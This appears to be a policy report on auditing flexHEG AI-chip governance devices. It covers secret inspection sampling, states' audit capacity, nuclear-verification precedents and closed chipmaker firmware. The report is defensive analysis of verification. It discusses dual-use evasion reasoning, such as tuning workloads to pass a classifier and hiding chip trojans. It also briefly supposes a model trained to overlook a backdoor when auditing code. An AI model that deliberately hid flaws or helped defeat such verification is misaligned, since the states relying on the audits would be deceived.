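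An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a chip is secure. Raspberry Pi's second contest, for an attack on its encryption software, had no winner after almost six months. The company then switched off one of the defences and later moved the deadline to October 31, 2026, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. One reader called the $20,000 prize far too low to attract the right people. An intelligence agency might pay much more for a way into a rival's AI chips, so rewards for attacking a flexHEG device would have to be far larger.

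When another reader asked whether the first contest publicized attacks, Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, agreed that it did. He added that the best strategy may change as more devices with critical flaws come into use. For flexHEG, this is a good reason to publish the design and pay people to attack prototypes before mass production starts. Fixing a flaw at that stage would require a new version of the chip, but after a million deliveries it might require replacing a million devices.

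### What an open system can keep secret

Keys have to stay secret in any design. If a device's key leaks, the parties can stop accepting that device's signatures.

Inspectors can also keep secret which chips they will check. Suppose they plan to examine 100 of a data center's 10,000 chips. An owner that knows which ones can safely tamper with the other 9,900. If it doesn't know and tampers with 300, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those. The choice has to stay secret only until the inspection, and the method of choosing can be public. The owner might worry that inspectors will pick its most sensitive machines, so both sides could choose the chips using a random number that they each contribute to but neither controls.

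The rules that classify workloads are a harder case. Petrie and Aarne describe software that would judge whether a workload was allowed from its power use, memory and communication patterns. Such software makes mistakes, and an owner with a copy could privately alter a forbidden workload until it passed. If each altered version had a 1% chance of passing, the owner would have an even chance of finding one that passed within 69 attempts. If the rules were secret, the owner would have to test each version on the monitored chips, and the first attempt would have a 99% chance of being detected. The risk of detection would deter a covert adversary but not an overt one.

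Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep the rules secret from a state, and they note that some agreements depend on the mechanism being open. States that must approve firmware would not want to sign rules they could not read. A secret classifier could also be designed to detect activity outside the agreement, such as military work, and report it as a violation. Even an accidental false report would be hard to challenge. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a wrongly accused developer could reproduce the error on a harmless workload instead of revealing the real one, but the developer would have difficulty finding an example without knowing the rules. Secret classifiers therefore suit a government monitoring companies better than rival states monitoring each other.

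Petrie and Aarne also propose a way to deter cheating without hiding the current rules. The devices would keep their logs, and the parties would occasionally improve the classifier and rerun it on the old logs. An owner could design a disguise that passed the current rules but could not test it against future ones. The penalty for cheating would have to be large enough to matter years later, and the owner must not be able to change the logs in the meantime.

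### Between secrecy and publication

States could share the whole design with each other without publishing it. They could improve on the Skipjack review by choosing their own experts, keeping complete copies, running tests on their own computers and taking as long as they needed. This would answer most of a participating state's concerns. But companies, citizens and other countries would have to trust that the reviewing governments had not agreed to keep a weakness they could use. Many people in several rival governments would also know the design, and a leak might go unnoticed.

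Another option is to publish the parts that outsiders can check by reading, mainly the firmware and chip logic, and share drawings of the enclosure only with the parties and selected laboratories. This would be consistent with Aarne and Petrie's view that physical defences are harder to verify than code. However, the enclosure is the least certain part of the device, and it would get the fewest reviewers. Aarne and Petrie's plan to give security researchers randomly chosen devices would partly make up for this, because researchers could attack the finished enclosure without the drawings.

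Any arrangement needs a delay before newly discovered flaws are published. Blaze sent his paper to the NSA before publishing it, and a flexHEG researcher could also report a flaw privately and wait for a fix. All the parties would have to receive the report at the same time, or the first to hear could exploit the flaw against the others. The delay could be a few weeks for firmware. A silicon fix might take a year and would not reach existing chips, so the parties could inspect more often until they had replaced the affected devices.

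Delays could also protect the owner's records. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators might receive detailed logs only after a set period, when the methods they reveal are less valuable. Alternatively, owners could keep the logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and hand them over only after an incident. Either way, the public could read all the code that produces the logs while the logs stayed private, but inspectors might learn of a violation too late to stop it.

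## Which states could carry out the audit?

Any government can download a published design, but most couldn't tell whether it was safe, and even fewer could tell whether the chips in a data center matched it. Auditing a flexHEG device involves several jobs that require very different people and equipment.

| Job | People | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Security engineers | Ordinary computers | Source code and build tools |
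| Checking proofs | Specialists in formal verification | Ordinary computers | The proofs and the exact properties they cover |
| Reviewing the layout | Chip designers | Design software and a computing cluster | Layout files and usually the foundry's confidential cell library |
| Imaging chips | Laboratory technicians and image analysts | Etching equipment and electron microscopes | Randomly chosen chips and an outline of the layout |
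| Observing a foundry | Engineers who know the manufacturing process | Cameras and seals | Permission to enter the factory |
| Inspecting data centers | Trained inspectors | Cameras, seals and a register of chips | Permission to enter and to take devices away |

Reading the code takes little labor if the designers keep it short. Baker and colleagues point out that some open-source hypervisors, which isolate different pieces of software on the same machine, have only tens of thousands of lines. At 50 lines an hour, one person could read 50,000 lines in about six months. Linux has millions of lines, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years despite decades of scrutiny.

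Checking layouts takes more computing power. An auditor could rerun the design software to see whether the published logic produces the same layout, but Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon figure that such jobs now use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores per design. A guarantee processor is much smaller than a GPU, so checking its layout would presumably take far fewer cores. The software may also produce a different layout each time it runs.

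Imaging costs the most. Imaging a tenth of the sample from a million devices within a year would take 34 microscopes. At a guess of $3 million each, they would cost about $100 million, as much as Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for developing the whole flexHEG system. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by dissecting many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer, but that takes even more microscopes.

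The main obstacle to auditing foundries and data centers is getting access. Aarne and Petrie propose an observer in the factory from each major bloc, which would leave states outside the blocs without one. Data centers are more promising for those states, because counting chips and checking seals doesn't require rare expertise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasizes that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet.

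### Who has the people and the machines?

In its first phase, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a group of about 30 countries, assessed existing national capacity to verify nuclear disarmament, according to NTI, the American nonprofit that helped found it. Nobody seems to have assessed national capacity to audit chips, so the last column of this table is inferred from each place's industry and published research.

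| Place | Relevant industry and institutions | What it could probably audit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, Intel's factories, the NSA | Everything, though it needs TSMC's cooperation to observe the production of most AI chips |
| China | The foundry SMIC, many chip designers, large security agencies | Everything on older chips, but it would need an invitation to the most advanced foundries |
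| Taiwan | TSMC | Layouts, imaging and production, perhaps better than anyone |
| South Korea | Samsung's foundry and two of the main makers of AI chips' memory | Layouts, imaging and production |
| Japan | Makers of electron microscopes and mask-writing machines | Imaging, and production with older processes |
| Netherlands | ASML, the chipmaker NXP, hardware-security laboratories | Code, imaging and manufacturing equipment |
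| Rest of the EU | Security laboratories in Germany, Belgium and France, and factories for older processes | Code, proofs, and imaging of older chips |
| States with little chip industry | Universities and software companies | Code, some proofs, and data centers |

The United States has the widest range of relevant skills. Its Defense Department also runs a Trusted Foundry Program, which Baker and colleagues mention as one way for a state to get chips from a manufacturer it trusts. But China would have little reason to accept an American audit in place of its own.

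China's capacity is harder to judge. SMIC is several years behind TSMC, partly because export controls keep it from buying ASML's most advanced machines. The Chinese government can review code, and Chinese chip companies have strong reasons to take Nvidia's products apart. But in the H20 dispute, the regulator asked Nvidia for documents and didn't publish a scan of the chip. Chinese laboratories may have been unable to search a whole GPU, or may have searched one and found nothing, or Beijing may not have wanted to reveal what they can do.

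Taiwan's engineers know the most about how an AI chip should look, but TSMC would also have the best opportunity to alter one, so someone else has to check TSMC's work. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China would almost certainly object to Taiwan joining a treaty as a state.

Japanese researchers showed in 2014 that they could photograph changes to a chip's dopants. The Japanese company NuFlare makes machines that draw masks with 260,000 electron beams at once. Baker and colleagues cite these machines as a sign that imaging with many beams could become much faster.

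The best public evidence about imaging comes from the experiment by Puschner and colleagues in Germany, which has no factory that could make an H100. Ruhr University Bochum says a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results. So a state doesn't need a leading foundry to image a 28 nanometer chip, and many well-equipped universities could probably learn to do it. Far fewer laboratories could image a chip made with the process Nvidia uses for Blackwell, so using an older process for the guarantee processor would let more states inspect it.

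A state with little chip industry has much more choice over the equipment it uses to check someone else's data center than over the hardware inside that data center. Baker and colleagues note that it could buy computers from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers.

### Finding flaws and keeping them

A state that can audit a device can also look for ways to break it. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. In 2017 someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

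Suppose states A and B each independently have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in the guarantee processor, and state C has no way to look. C has a 51% chance of hearing about the flaw if A and B report everything they find, and no chance if they both keep quiet. If A finds the flaw, there is a 70% chance that B has missed it, so keeping it secret could give A a private way to cheat or spy. A might report the flaw for fear that B has found it too, but a 30% chance of that may not be enough to persuade A.

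A vote on firmware updates wouldn't solve C's problem, because C can't evaluate the code and would in practice copy another state's vote. C's safest rule might be to sign only after two rivals have signed, since each would object to a backdoor that favored the other. This would protect C from a trick by one rival, but not from a flaw that both have found or a new rule that both like.

Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for secret data centers and report them to an international body, as agencies have done with undeclared nuclear sites. But intelligence is also hard for third parties to check, which Baker and colleagues list as a disadvantage. In 2003 the United States used faulty intelligence to argue that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and most governments had no way to check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check one part and found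 that documents about an alleged Iraqi uranium purchase were forged.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a clause from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under which each party monitors the other with its own satellites and other remote sensing, and promises not to interfere with the other's. A state without satellites would gain little from this clause. It would gain more from another precedent the draft quotes, the right of any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention to request an inspection of any site in another party's territory. A small state could use that right without a laboratory, but it would depend on international inspectors to carry out the inspection.

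### Can outsiders rely on two rivals?

Aarne and Petrie argue that if two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they trust the blocs not to collude.

This is a good argument if the outsider only wants to read the device's reports. Suppose Brazil wants to know whether an American data center has kept to a limit on training. The American processor can't falsify the answer unless the Chinese one gives the same false answer. If Brazil thinks each bloc has a 5% chance of having hidden a way to falsify results, and the blocs act independently, the chance that both have done so is 0.25%. If they might be working together, that chance could be as high as 5%.

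The argument is much weaker if Brazil owns the device, because one bad processor is enough to leak a secret or halt the chip. If each of the two processors has a 5% chance of containing a hidden leak, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one does. Brazil would also be exposed to two possible kill switches, either of which could halt the chip without any collusion.

If TSMC made both blocs' processors, the processors wouldn't be fully independent, because one foundry could alter both. A 28 nanometer design would avoid this, because China can make such chips at home. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025) proposes a metric for the severity of supply-chain threats when adversaries collude. Such an analysis could help outsiders see which companies would have to cooperate in an attack, but not whether two governments would cooperate.

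Rivals may also cooperate openly against other states. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most states from acquiring the nuclear weapons that both countries kept. Two AI powers might similarly agree on firmware that limits large training runs in other countries. Those countries could read the rule in the published code but would have no vote on it.

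### What Norway could verify

Nuclear disarmament is the closest precedent for sharing audit capacity. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began studying how a non-nuclear state could check that another state had dismantled a warhead.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an exercise from June 2009 in which they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. British inspectors followed the parts in sealed containers for several days. Norway, as host, supplied all the equipment for the secure area. To stop Norway from replacing the seals, the inspectors added glitter in an adhesive, photographed the random pattern, and used their own software to compare the photographs. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.

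By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it was the declared type of bomb to begin with. The partners call this the initialization problem.

In December 2010, Norwegians inspected part of a British nuclear weapons site. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were built. The Norwegians left without a full understanding of the site and couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool their radiation detector.

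A state without a chip laboratory would be in much the same position. It could follow sealed devices from a factory to a data center, but it couldn't confirm that the processor inside was the agreed one. The cause is different, though, because nuclear states have to keep warhead designs from Norway, whereas the design of a flexHEG device would be public. A state without a laboratory lacks skill and equipment, and it could buy or borrow both.

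The most useful part of the project for chips may be the measuring instrument the two countries designed together. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, then take the original away for examination. The partners also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and low-level assembly code to find out which was easier to authenticate. Assembly code is harder for people to read, but it doesn't need a compiler, which is where Thompson hid his backdoor. Ten years later, *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics* (Chambers, 2020) still listed trust in another party's equipment among the key challenges.

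IPNDV extended this work to many more countries. According to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024), IPNDV judged that many states together should be able to monitor warhead dismantling without compromising safety or secrets. IPNDV also concluded that absolute confidence is impossible and that confidence builds over many inspections. However, Hiroshima for Peace quotes France and Germany, which ran two exercises for IPNDV, as saying that the dismantling itself has to happen out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors check what enters and leaves the dismantling area.

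Britain and the United States, which are close allies, held their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that it showed that inspectors' confidence could easily be disrupted. Shared expertise has also not led to an agreement to use it. The NPT review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to Wired-Gov's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

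### What AI changes

In 2025 Baker and colleagues suggested that AI could help auditors find flaws in code and reduce the labor of formal verification. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could find serious flaws in widely used software and write long proofs that a computer can check. This narrows the gap in auditing ability between states, though more for some auditing tasks than for others.

Proofs help weaker states the most, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it was hard. A state could use an American or Chinese model to prove that the firmware counter never decreases, then check the proof with a small program whose code its own engineers have read. The program would reject the proof if it contained an error, whether accidental or deliberate. The engineers would still have to confirm that the proof was about the right property, but that property might take one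 line to state even if the proof takes thousands.

Searching for flaws is different because engineers can test any flaw a model finds, but if it finds none, they can't tell whether the code is sound or the model missed something. A developer under pressure from its government could even train a model to overlook a particular backdoor. Auditors could plant flaws as a test, but this would measure the model's performance only on the kinds of flaws they thought of. Using models from both blocs would be better protection.

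A state that sends the code to a foreign company's model may reveal to that company any flaw the model finds. The state can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, though the best closed models are usually ahead. The strongest AI developers and their governments may also have unreleased models, so they could keep some advantage. But if dozens of states can search the same code cheaply, a flaw is less likely to stay secret for five years, and a state that finds one has less reason to keep it to itself.

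None of this shows what is in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues point out that the first code a chip runs at start-up reports on its own integrity, so malicious code could hide its presence. To rule this out, someone may have to take the chip apart and read the memory that holds the code. They also warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the functions it is supposed to control. An AI system could help trace the wires in a microscope image, but someone has to get the chip, remove its layers and take the image.

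### Sharing the work

States could share the expensive equipment. The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna and also sends samples to laboratories in member states, under code numbers that hide where the samples came from. The same method would suit chips. A laboratory would recognize a chip's design, but if the serial numbers were removed, it wouldn't know whose data center the chip came from, so it couldn't choose whose cheating to cover up.

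Sending chips to several laboratories would help even if some were corrupt. Suppose four of 12 laboratories would hide a particular trojan and the other eight would find it. A state that picks one laboratory at random has a one-in-three chance of getting a false report. If it sends altered chips to three picked at random, the chance that all three are corrupt is less than 2%. Thirty countries could split the cost of the $100 million set of microscopes for a little over $3 million each, not counting staff. Agreeing on which country would host the microscopes would be harder, since Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily create a body that all the major powers would trust.

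A state without its own specialists could appoint foreign ones as its inspectors. Chile, for example, might hire a team from a German university to examine its share of the sampled devices. This is probably the fastest remedy, but hosts would worry that a hired expert was working for a rival's intelligence agency. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can refuse particular inspectors, and chip factories would surely want the same right. If a host can refuse everyone a small state proposes, that state's right to choose its inspectors has little value.

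Training takes longer but leaves a state less dependent on others. In 2019 Norway proposed a United Nations trust fund to build expertise in nuclear disarmament verification, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. Britain and Norway also ran six exercises for students from countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa. For chips, training money would probably be best spent on code review and data-center inspections, because people trained in these could do useful work without a microscope.

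Published evidence would help every state. The Bochum team put its chip images, design data and software online, and the later analysis of those images needed only a laptop. A state without a laboratory could also analyze published images, but it would have to trust that they were genuine.

A state could partly test a laboratory's comparison of a chip with its design file by doing what the Bochum red team did and making a few secret changes to the file. A laboratory that didn't report them would not have done the comparison properly. But a laboratory protecting a particular trojan could report every planted change and still retouch the image where the trojan was. To catch that, the state would need images of another chip from the same batch, taken by a laboratory in the rival bloc.

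## Why do chipmakers keep firmware closed?

Anyone who wants to read the source code of an AI chip's firmware has to get it from the chipmaker. Nvidia, AMD and Intel have all published some of the code that runs on or around their processors, but much of the firmware with the most control over the hardware is still closed at each company.

### What Nvidia has opened

An Nvidia chip typically contains between 10 and 40 small control processors, separate from the units that do the AI arithmetic. They handle jobs such as power management, security and setting up the memory. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), Nvidia builds them on RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use. An instruction set is a list of the commands a processor must understand. Although RISC-V's list is public, Nvidia can keep secret both the circuits that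 carry out the commands and the programs that run on them.

One of these processors, the GPU system processor, has full access to the GPU, including its memory. To make the GPU do something, the server sends this processor a general command. The processor's firmware translates the command into changes to individual registers, which hold the settings that control the circuits.

Only firmware that Nvidia has signed can run on the system processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the process for the H100's generation and Blackwell. A dedicated security processor starts from permanent code as soon as the GPU has power. The driver, the program through which the server's operating system controls the GPU, gives the security processor the location and signature of a small piece of firmware. The security processor checks the signature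 and starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the system processor's firmware. Older GPUs took more steps but also checked signatures in hardware, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* shows.

In 2022, Nvidia began publishing the driver's kernel modules, the part that runs inside the operating system. These open modules are now the standard version, and Blackwell and later GPUs require them, as does Nvidia's confidential-computing mode. But they use the same closed firmware as the proprietary modules. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* explains that the GPU's system processor can take over tasks that the driver used to perform on the server's main processor. Each task that moves there moves from published code into closed firmware.

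The closed firmware is large. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that NVIDIA's firmware for three generations of consumer GPUs took up 62 megabytes, while AMD's for more than a decade of GPUs took up 80. Auditors would also have to keep up with new releases. NVIDIA requires all driver components to come from the same release, so a data center could not install a new driver and keep the firmware its auditors had already approved.

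### AMD and Intel

In 2023 AMD released part of the source code that runs on its security processor. The code is for SEV, a feature of its server processors that encrypts the memory of virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real machine). Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, applauded the decision to open "portions" of the security firmware, according to IT-Online. AMD says the source matches version 1.55.25 for one generation of chips, so an auditor may learn little from it about a server running another version. AMD's licence lets people copy, modify and share the code, but only for use with AMD hardware, and the company does not accept contributions.

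AMD's other project, openSIL, is open code for setting up a processor at start-up. The firmware company 3mdeb (2026) used it in July to release open firmware for a desktop motherboard, with 79.1% less closed code than the manufacturer's version. Most of the remaining closed code belongs to AMD's security processor. The 79.1% reduction overstates how much control the owner gains, because many of openSIL's settings only mirror a configuration file that the security processor reads and whose format AMD has not publicly documented. The security processor also runs the module that attests to which firmware the computer started, so a buyer who wanted proof that the computer was running the open firmware would have to rely on closed code.

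AMD planned to bring openSIL to its Venice server chips in 2026 and to desktop chips in the first half of 2027, according to Mujtaba's *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen “Medusa” CPUs*. Under an earlier roadmap, covered in Phoronix's *AMD Reveals Latest Plans For Open-Source openSIL With Replacing AGESA*, Venice would still rely on closed code that the security processor runs before the main processor starts.

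Intel similarly publishes some code and keeps other code closed. It has published the source code for its TDX module, which isolates protected virtual machines. But according to a summary on daily.dev, 3mdeb's earlier firmware for an Intel motherboard depended on Intel's closed start-up package. Petrie and Aarne describe the Management Engine, a separate processor inside many Intel chips, as closed-source and obfuscated. In July 2026, 3mdeb wrote that all modern AMD and Intel platforms required closed firmware from the chipmaker.

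### What the companies are protecting

Protecting trade secrets is probably the strongest reason. The firmware of Nvidia's system processor turns commands into register settings, so its source code would show competitors what many of the registers do and how the GPU divides its resources among users. Competitors can already download the compiled firmware and try to reverse-engineer it, but this is slow. AMD's licence for its SEV source code reflects a related worry about intellectual property, since it forbids readers to use the code to develop patentable inventions or to help analyze their own patents.

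Closed firmware also lets a company sell similar hardware at different prices. AMD uses its security processor's firmware to block memory encryption on some cheaper Ryzen chips. It has lifted the block for the Ryzen 9000 series but not for the chips 3mdeb worked on, and 3mdeb could not lift it. Petrie and Aarne note that Intel's Management Engine handles "capability licensing". Nvidia's security processor controls settings called "knobs", which include confidential computing, NVLink, and the sharing of one GPU among virtual machines. Nvidia could use these settings as sales tools, though the Linux kernel documentation does not describe them that way. But a company can publish its firmware code and still keep this control if it holds the signing key.

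Suppliers' confidentiality terms explain why chip designs are closed better than they explain why firmware is. A chip's layout contains the foundry's cell drawings, as in the partly open security chips, but its firmware does not. Some firmware may still include a supplier's code for setting up a licensed component. But Nvidia designs its own RISC-V cores, so it would not need another processor designer's permission to publish them.

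Legal liability seems a weak reason to keep firmware closed. In its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD accepts "no liability of any kind" for the use of its products beyond what its contracts specify, and its source licence contains a similar disclaimer. The greater danger is that publishing firmware might help attackers find flaws before the company can fix them. Nvidia uses the same basic software, including the start-up code and operating system, for more than 30 control applications, so a single flaw could affect many parts of a chip. It employs its own hackers to look for flaws before attackers find them.

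Support costs are a stronger reason to avoid maintaining extra versions than to avoid publishing firmware. AMD (2026) says that computer makers offer its server processors in more than 450 platforms, and that each platform requires work that includes firmware validation and qualification. A special governance version would add to that work. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an employee explains that Nvidia made the open kernel modules the default largely because testing three configurations was expensive. The employee was not aware of any plans to publish other parts of the driver software.

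The fear of losing foreign buyers is mainly a reason to refuse governance functions, as Nvidia did in its "No Kill Switches" post. China's reaction to the H20 showed that even an unproven suspicion can threaten sales. Publishing the firmware might reassure those buyers if it contained no such function, but it would confirm their fears if the source revealed a licence check controlled by Washington.

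### Why rivals share a root of trust

Nvidia and AMD compete to sell GPUs, yet both help run Caliptra, the shared open root of trust. Google and Microsoft, their partners in the project, buy chips from several companies and design some of their own, so a shared design lets their engineers audit one root of trust instead of several. Nvidia and AMD give away little by sharing it, because it does not make a GPU faster, and they can split the cost of something their largest customers want. Nvidia made a similar choice when it submitted one of its RISC-V extensions, useful for safety and security, to the public standard.

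Chipmakers seem most willing to open the parts that customers must trust or connect to, and least willing to open the parts that reveal how a chip works internally. A guarantee processor would mostly fall in the first group. But Caliptra may be easy for chipmakers to accept because it leaves everything else closed.

### Which routes still need the chipmaker?

Petrie and Aarne's options differ in how much they depend on the company that designed the AI chip.

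| Route | What an outsider could do alone | Whose help it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware for the GPU's control processors | Write and publish the code | Nvidia's, to explain the hardware and sign the code |
| New firmware for another component on the board | Write and publish the code | That component's maker, for the same reasons |
| An open guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot | Design, publish and install it | Nvidia's, if it has to read GPU memory in confidential-computing mode |
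| A replacement network card | Design it and publish the design | The cloud company's, to fit it into the network |
| A replacement server-management module | Design, publish and install it | The server maker's, if the server doesn't follow the common standard |
| An interlock inside the AI chip or its package | Design the block and publish it | Nvidia's, to build it in |

The server-management module, which monitors things like power use, is a less familiar option. In servers that follow the common standard, it plugs in, so a data center can replace it without changing the main circuit board. Nvidia's NVL72 racks use the same electrical connections as the standard but a slightly smaller module. Petrie and Aarne think the module might be one of the simpler parts to replace. However, the AI chips' data does not pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

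A black-box interlock doesn't require Nvidia's consent if it sits outside the chip's package, such as on a network card. But the card could monitor NVLink traffic only if Nvidia's firmware let it read the GPUs' memory.

### Would an open guarantee processor reveal trade secrets?

Petrie and Aarne claim that a guarantee processor would contain no trade secrets. This is convincing for the processor's circuitry, because competitors would learn nothing about Blackwell from a circuit that stores keys and signs receipts. But the processor also needs code to interpret what it observes, and some of that code would describe the AI chip.

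| What the guarantee processor checks | What its published code might reveal |
|---|---|
| Power use | Typical power patterns, which any owner could measure |
| Network traffic | Little on standard connections, but the message format on NVLink |
| Memory contents | How the chip arranges data in memory |
| Performance counters | What each counter measures and how to read it |
| Instructions sent to the chip | The format and meaning of the instructions |
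| Results, by exact recomputation | How the chip rounds numbers and orders its additions |

More exact checks generally require the code to contain more detail about the chip. To reproduce a result bit for bit, the code has to imitate the chip's rounding, whereas Freivalds' test with some tolerance for error needs only the inputs and the claimed answer. Some of these details are public, since Nvidia documents many performance counters to help programmers speed up their software. The claim that governance firmware can be published without exposing trade secrets therefore holds well for a basic device that measures power, encrypts network traffic and signs statements, but it is doubtful for one that interprets every instruction.

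Nvidia could supply the sensitive part as a closed module and let selected experts review it under a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft has similarly let governments, including China's, examine Windows source code under controlled conditions since 2003. Nvidia would worry that Chinese reviewers might pass what they learned to Huawei, so it might let them read the code only on its own computers. The reviewers would then need a way to compile the code on equipment they trusted, so they could check that the result matched the hash a chip reports. The agreement would also have to let them tell every party about a flaw. Otherwise they could end up like the Trezor engineers, who found a vulnerability in another company's chip and could not warn anyone.

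### Paying or forcing chipmakers to cooperate

Large buyers could refuse to buy chips without an open guarantee processor. Whether they would depends partly on how much the processor adds to the price. Petrie and Aarne's rough guesses for a tolerable increase were 1–2% normally, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level political support.

For a data center costing $10 billion, the three levels would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. Even the lowest amount would cover Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for developing flexHEG, so development costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the percentages are based on what AI developers might accept and don't include what a chipmaker could lose if competitors copied its designs or foreign customers went elsewhere.

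Governments could ease exports for chipmakers that publish their firmware. Petrie and colleagues expect adoption to come largely from US export controls and from demand for better protection of AI models. They cite the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, under which approved data centers in many countries would have needed extensive security measures to run export-controlled models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. A later rule could grant larger or faster export licences for chips with an audited guarantee processor, which would give Nvidia a commercial reason to build one. But American officials might accept a closed mechanism that they had reviewed themselves, so the rule would have to explicitly require chipmakers to publish the firmware.

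A law could require chipmakers to publish their firmware and sign an approved governance version. If it applied to Nvidia, AMD and Intel, none would have to fear that the other two would study its code without revealing their own. The provisions of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes do not require publication. An American law could not easily override the confidentiality terms of a foreign foundry such as TSMC. China cannot order Nvidia to publish anything worldwide, but it could make publication a condition of selling in China.

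Any mandate would need careful wording. If a rule required only "published source code", AMD could satisfy it with its SEV release while keeping the rest of its security processor's firmware closed. To be useful to a rival state, the rule would have to cover every version of all the firmware that can affect the guarantee, let auditors share their findings, and require a reproducible build whose hash matches the one the chip attests. For an Nvidia GPU, the rule would have to cover the system processor's firmware and the permanent code that starts the security processor, among other firmware.
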